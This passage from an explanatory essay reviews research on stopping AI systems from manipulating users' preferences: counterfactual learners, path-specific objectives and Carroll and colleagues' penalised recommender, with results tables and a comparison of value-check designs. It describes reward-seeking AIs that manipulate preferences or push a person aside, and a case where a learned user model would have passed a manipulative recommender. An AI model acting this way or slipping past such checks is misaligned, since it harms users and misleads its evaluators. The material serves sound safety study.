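In the first row, the ordinary learner avoids asking because, while it remains officially undecided, it can collect the banker's reward and count half of it. In the second, it wastes time asking a question whose answer it already knows. In the third, it asks the father because he is closer.

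The counterfactual learner does better partly by definition, since the mother's answer is correct only because the researchers made asking her the default. Choosing a default for a real AI would also mean choosing whose values count. Armstrong and colleagues concede that a process people can modify while the AI is running will almost certainly be open to influence. To avoid that, designers would have to lock in much of the process in advance, including any mistakes they might later want to correct.

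*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes a way to keep an AI from earning reward by manipulating things such as users' preferences. Designers first mark part of the world as *delicate*, meaning that its ideal state is hard to specify and manipulating it could easily do harm. To estimate how that part would develop by default, they simulate a trusted policy, apply a rule for its natural development, or hold it at its present state. The AI then scores each possible action as if preferences would follow that default path, regardless of the action's actual effect on them. A meal planner trained this way would gain no reward from making its user prefer cheap noodles.

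In the simplest example, an AI wants to reach an ice cream before it melts, but a person is blocking the short path. An ordinary AI pushes the person into the river and earns 10 points, while the modified AI takes the long way round and earns 1. If the person ends up in the river by accident, the modified AI takes the short path. Similarly, an assistant modified this way could respond to a change in its user's values without having had any reason to cause that change.

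A system can still influence people's preferences after its incentive to do so is removed. When Farquhar and colleagues tried the method in a simulated recommender system, preferences still drifted, though more slowly. The simulated users became more interested in whatever they saw, so even random recommendations changed them somewhat. The method is safe only if the delicate part is *stable*, meaning that unintended side effects are unlikely to do harm. The researchers say this seems hard to prove.

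Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, estimate the influence before anyone deploys the system. They train a model on records of what users saw and chose, so that it learns to predict how preferences will change. They then simulate the same users with a new recommender and compare the results with two reference points: users' initial preferences, and the preferences they would have developed with random recommendations. The training objective counts all three:

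Σₜ [rₜ(uₜ) + ν₁rₜ(u₀) + ν₂rₜ(uₜ random)]

Here rₜ(u) is how much a user with preferences u would value the item chosen at step t, uₜ is the user's actual preferences, and u₀ is their initial ones. ν₁ and ν₂ are the weights on the reference points. A recommender that gets users to like content they would otherwise have disliked gains on the first term but loses on the others. This method penalizes influence, whereas Kanwal and Tran's constraint sets a hard limit on it.

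In the main simulation, with equal weights, the results were as follows.

| Recommender | By current preferences | By initial preferences | By preferences under random recommendations | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-term, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Long-term, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The penalty reduced engagement, the measure in the first column of numbers, by about 30%. The penalised system was trained to maximise the total, so its higher total shows that the training worked as intended, not that users were better off.

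Real developers can't observe preferences directly, so in a further test, which matters more for value checks, the researchers repeated the training and scoring with their learned model of users. The model still ranked the penalised system above the unpenalised one, but it gave the unpenalised system a total of 7.17 when the true total was 3.36. An examiner who relied on the model and set the pass mark at 5 would have passed the unpenalised system, even though it was manipulative.

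Every user in these experiments was simulated, and the researchers built the environment so that it rewarded manipulation. Their method also assumes that designers know how preferences lead to choices. In their later paper on changing reward functions, Carroll and colleagues liken this method and path-specific objectives to the natural-shifts rule, and they liken current-reward-function optimisation to the initial-reward rule. Both rules would push Derek into a life of poetry he hated, so an AI trained by any of these methods would still need checking.

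### What each check catches

The table is based on the assumptions that the snapshot predates the AI and that the check across several dates uses a list of questions fixed in advance. None of the designs would catch a mistaken moral view that people held before the AI arrived and would have kept without it.

| Design | AI hasn't kept up with a change people made themselves | AI has moved users towards its own values | AI has kept users from changing | AI has moved users and non-users alike | Main drawback |
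|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dated snapshot | no | yes, if its values conflict with the old answers | no | yes, if its values conflict with the old answers | fails an AI that follows a good change |
| Repeated questioning | yes | no | no | no | treats influenced answers as correct |
| Agreement across dates | yes, but also fails an AI that has kept up | yes, if its values conflict with the old answers | no | yes, if its values conflict with the old answers | gives a clear verdict only where people haven't changed |
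| Users v non-users | yes, judged by non-users' answers | yes | yes, if non-users change | no | requires withholding the AI |
| Estimate of values without the AI | yes, if the estimate is right | yes, if the estimate is right | yes, if the estimate is right | yes, if the estimate is right | nobody can observe the true answer |
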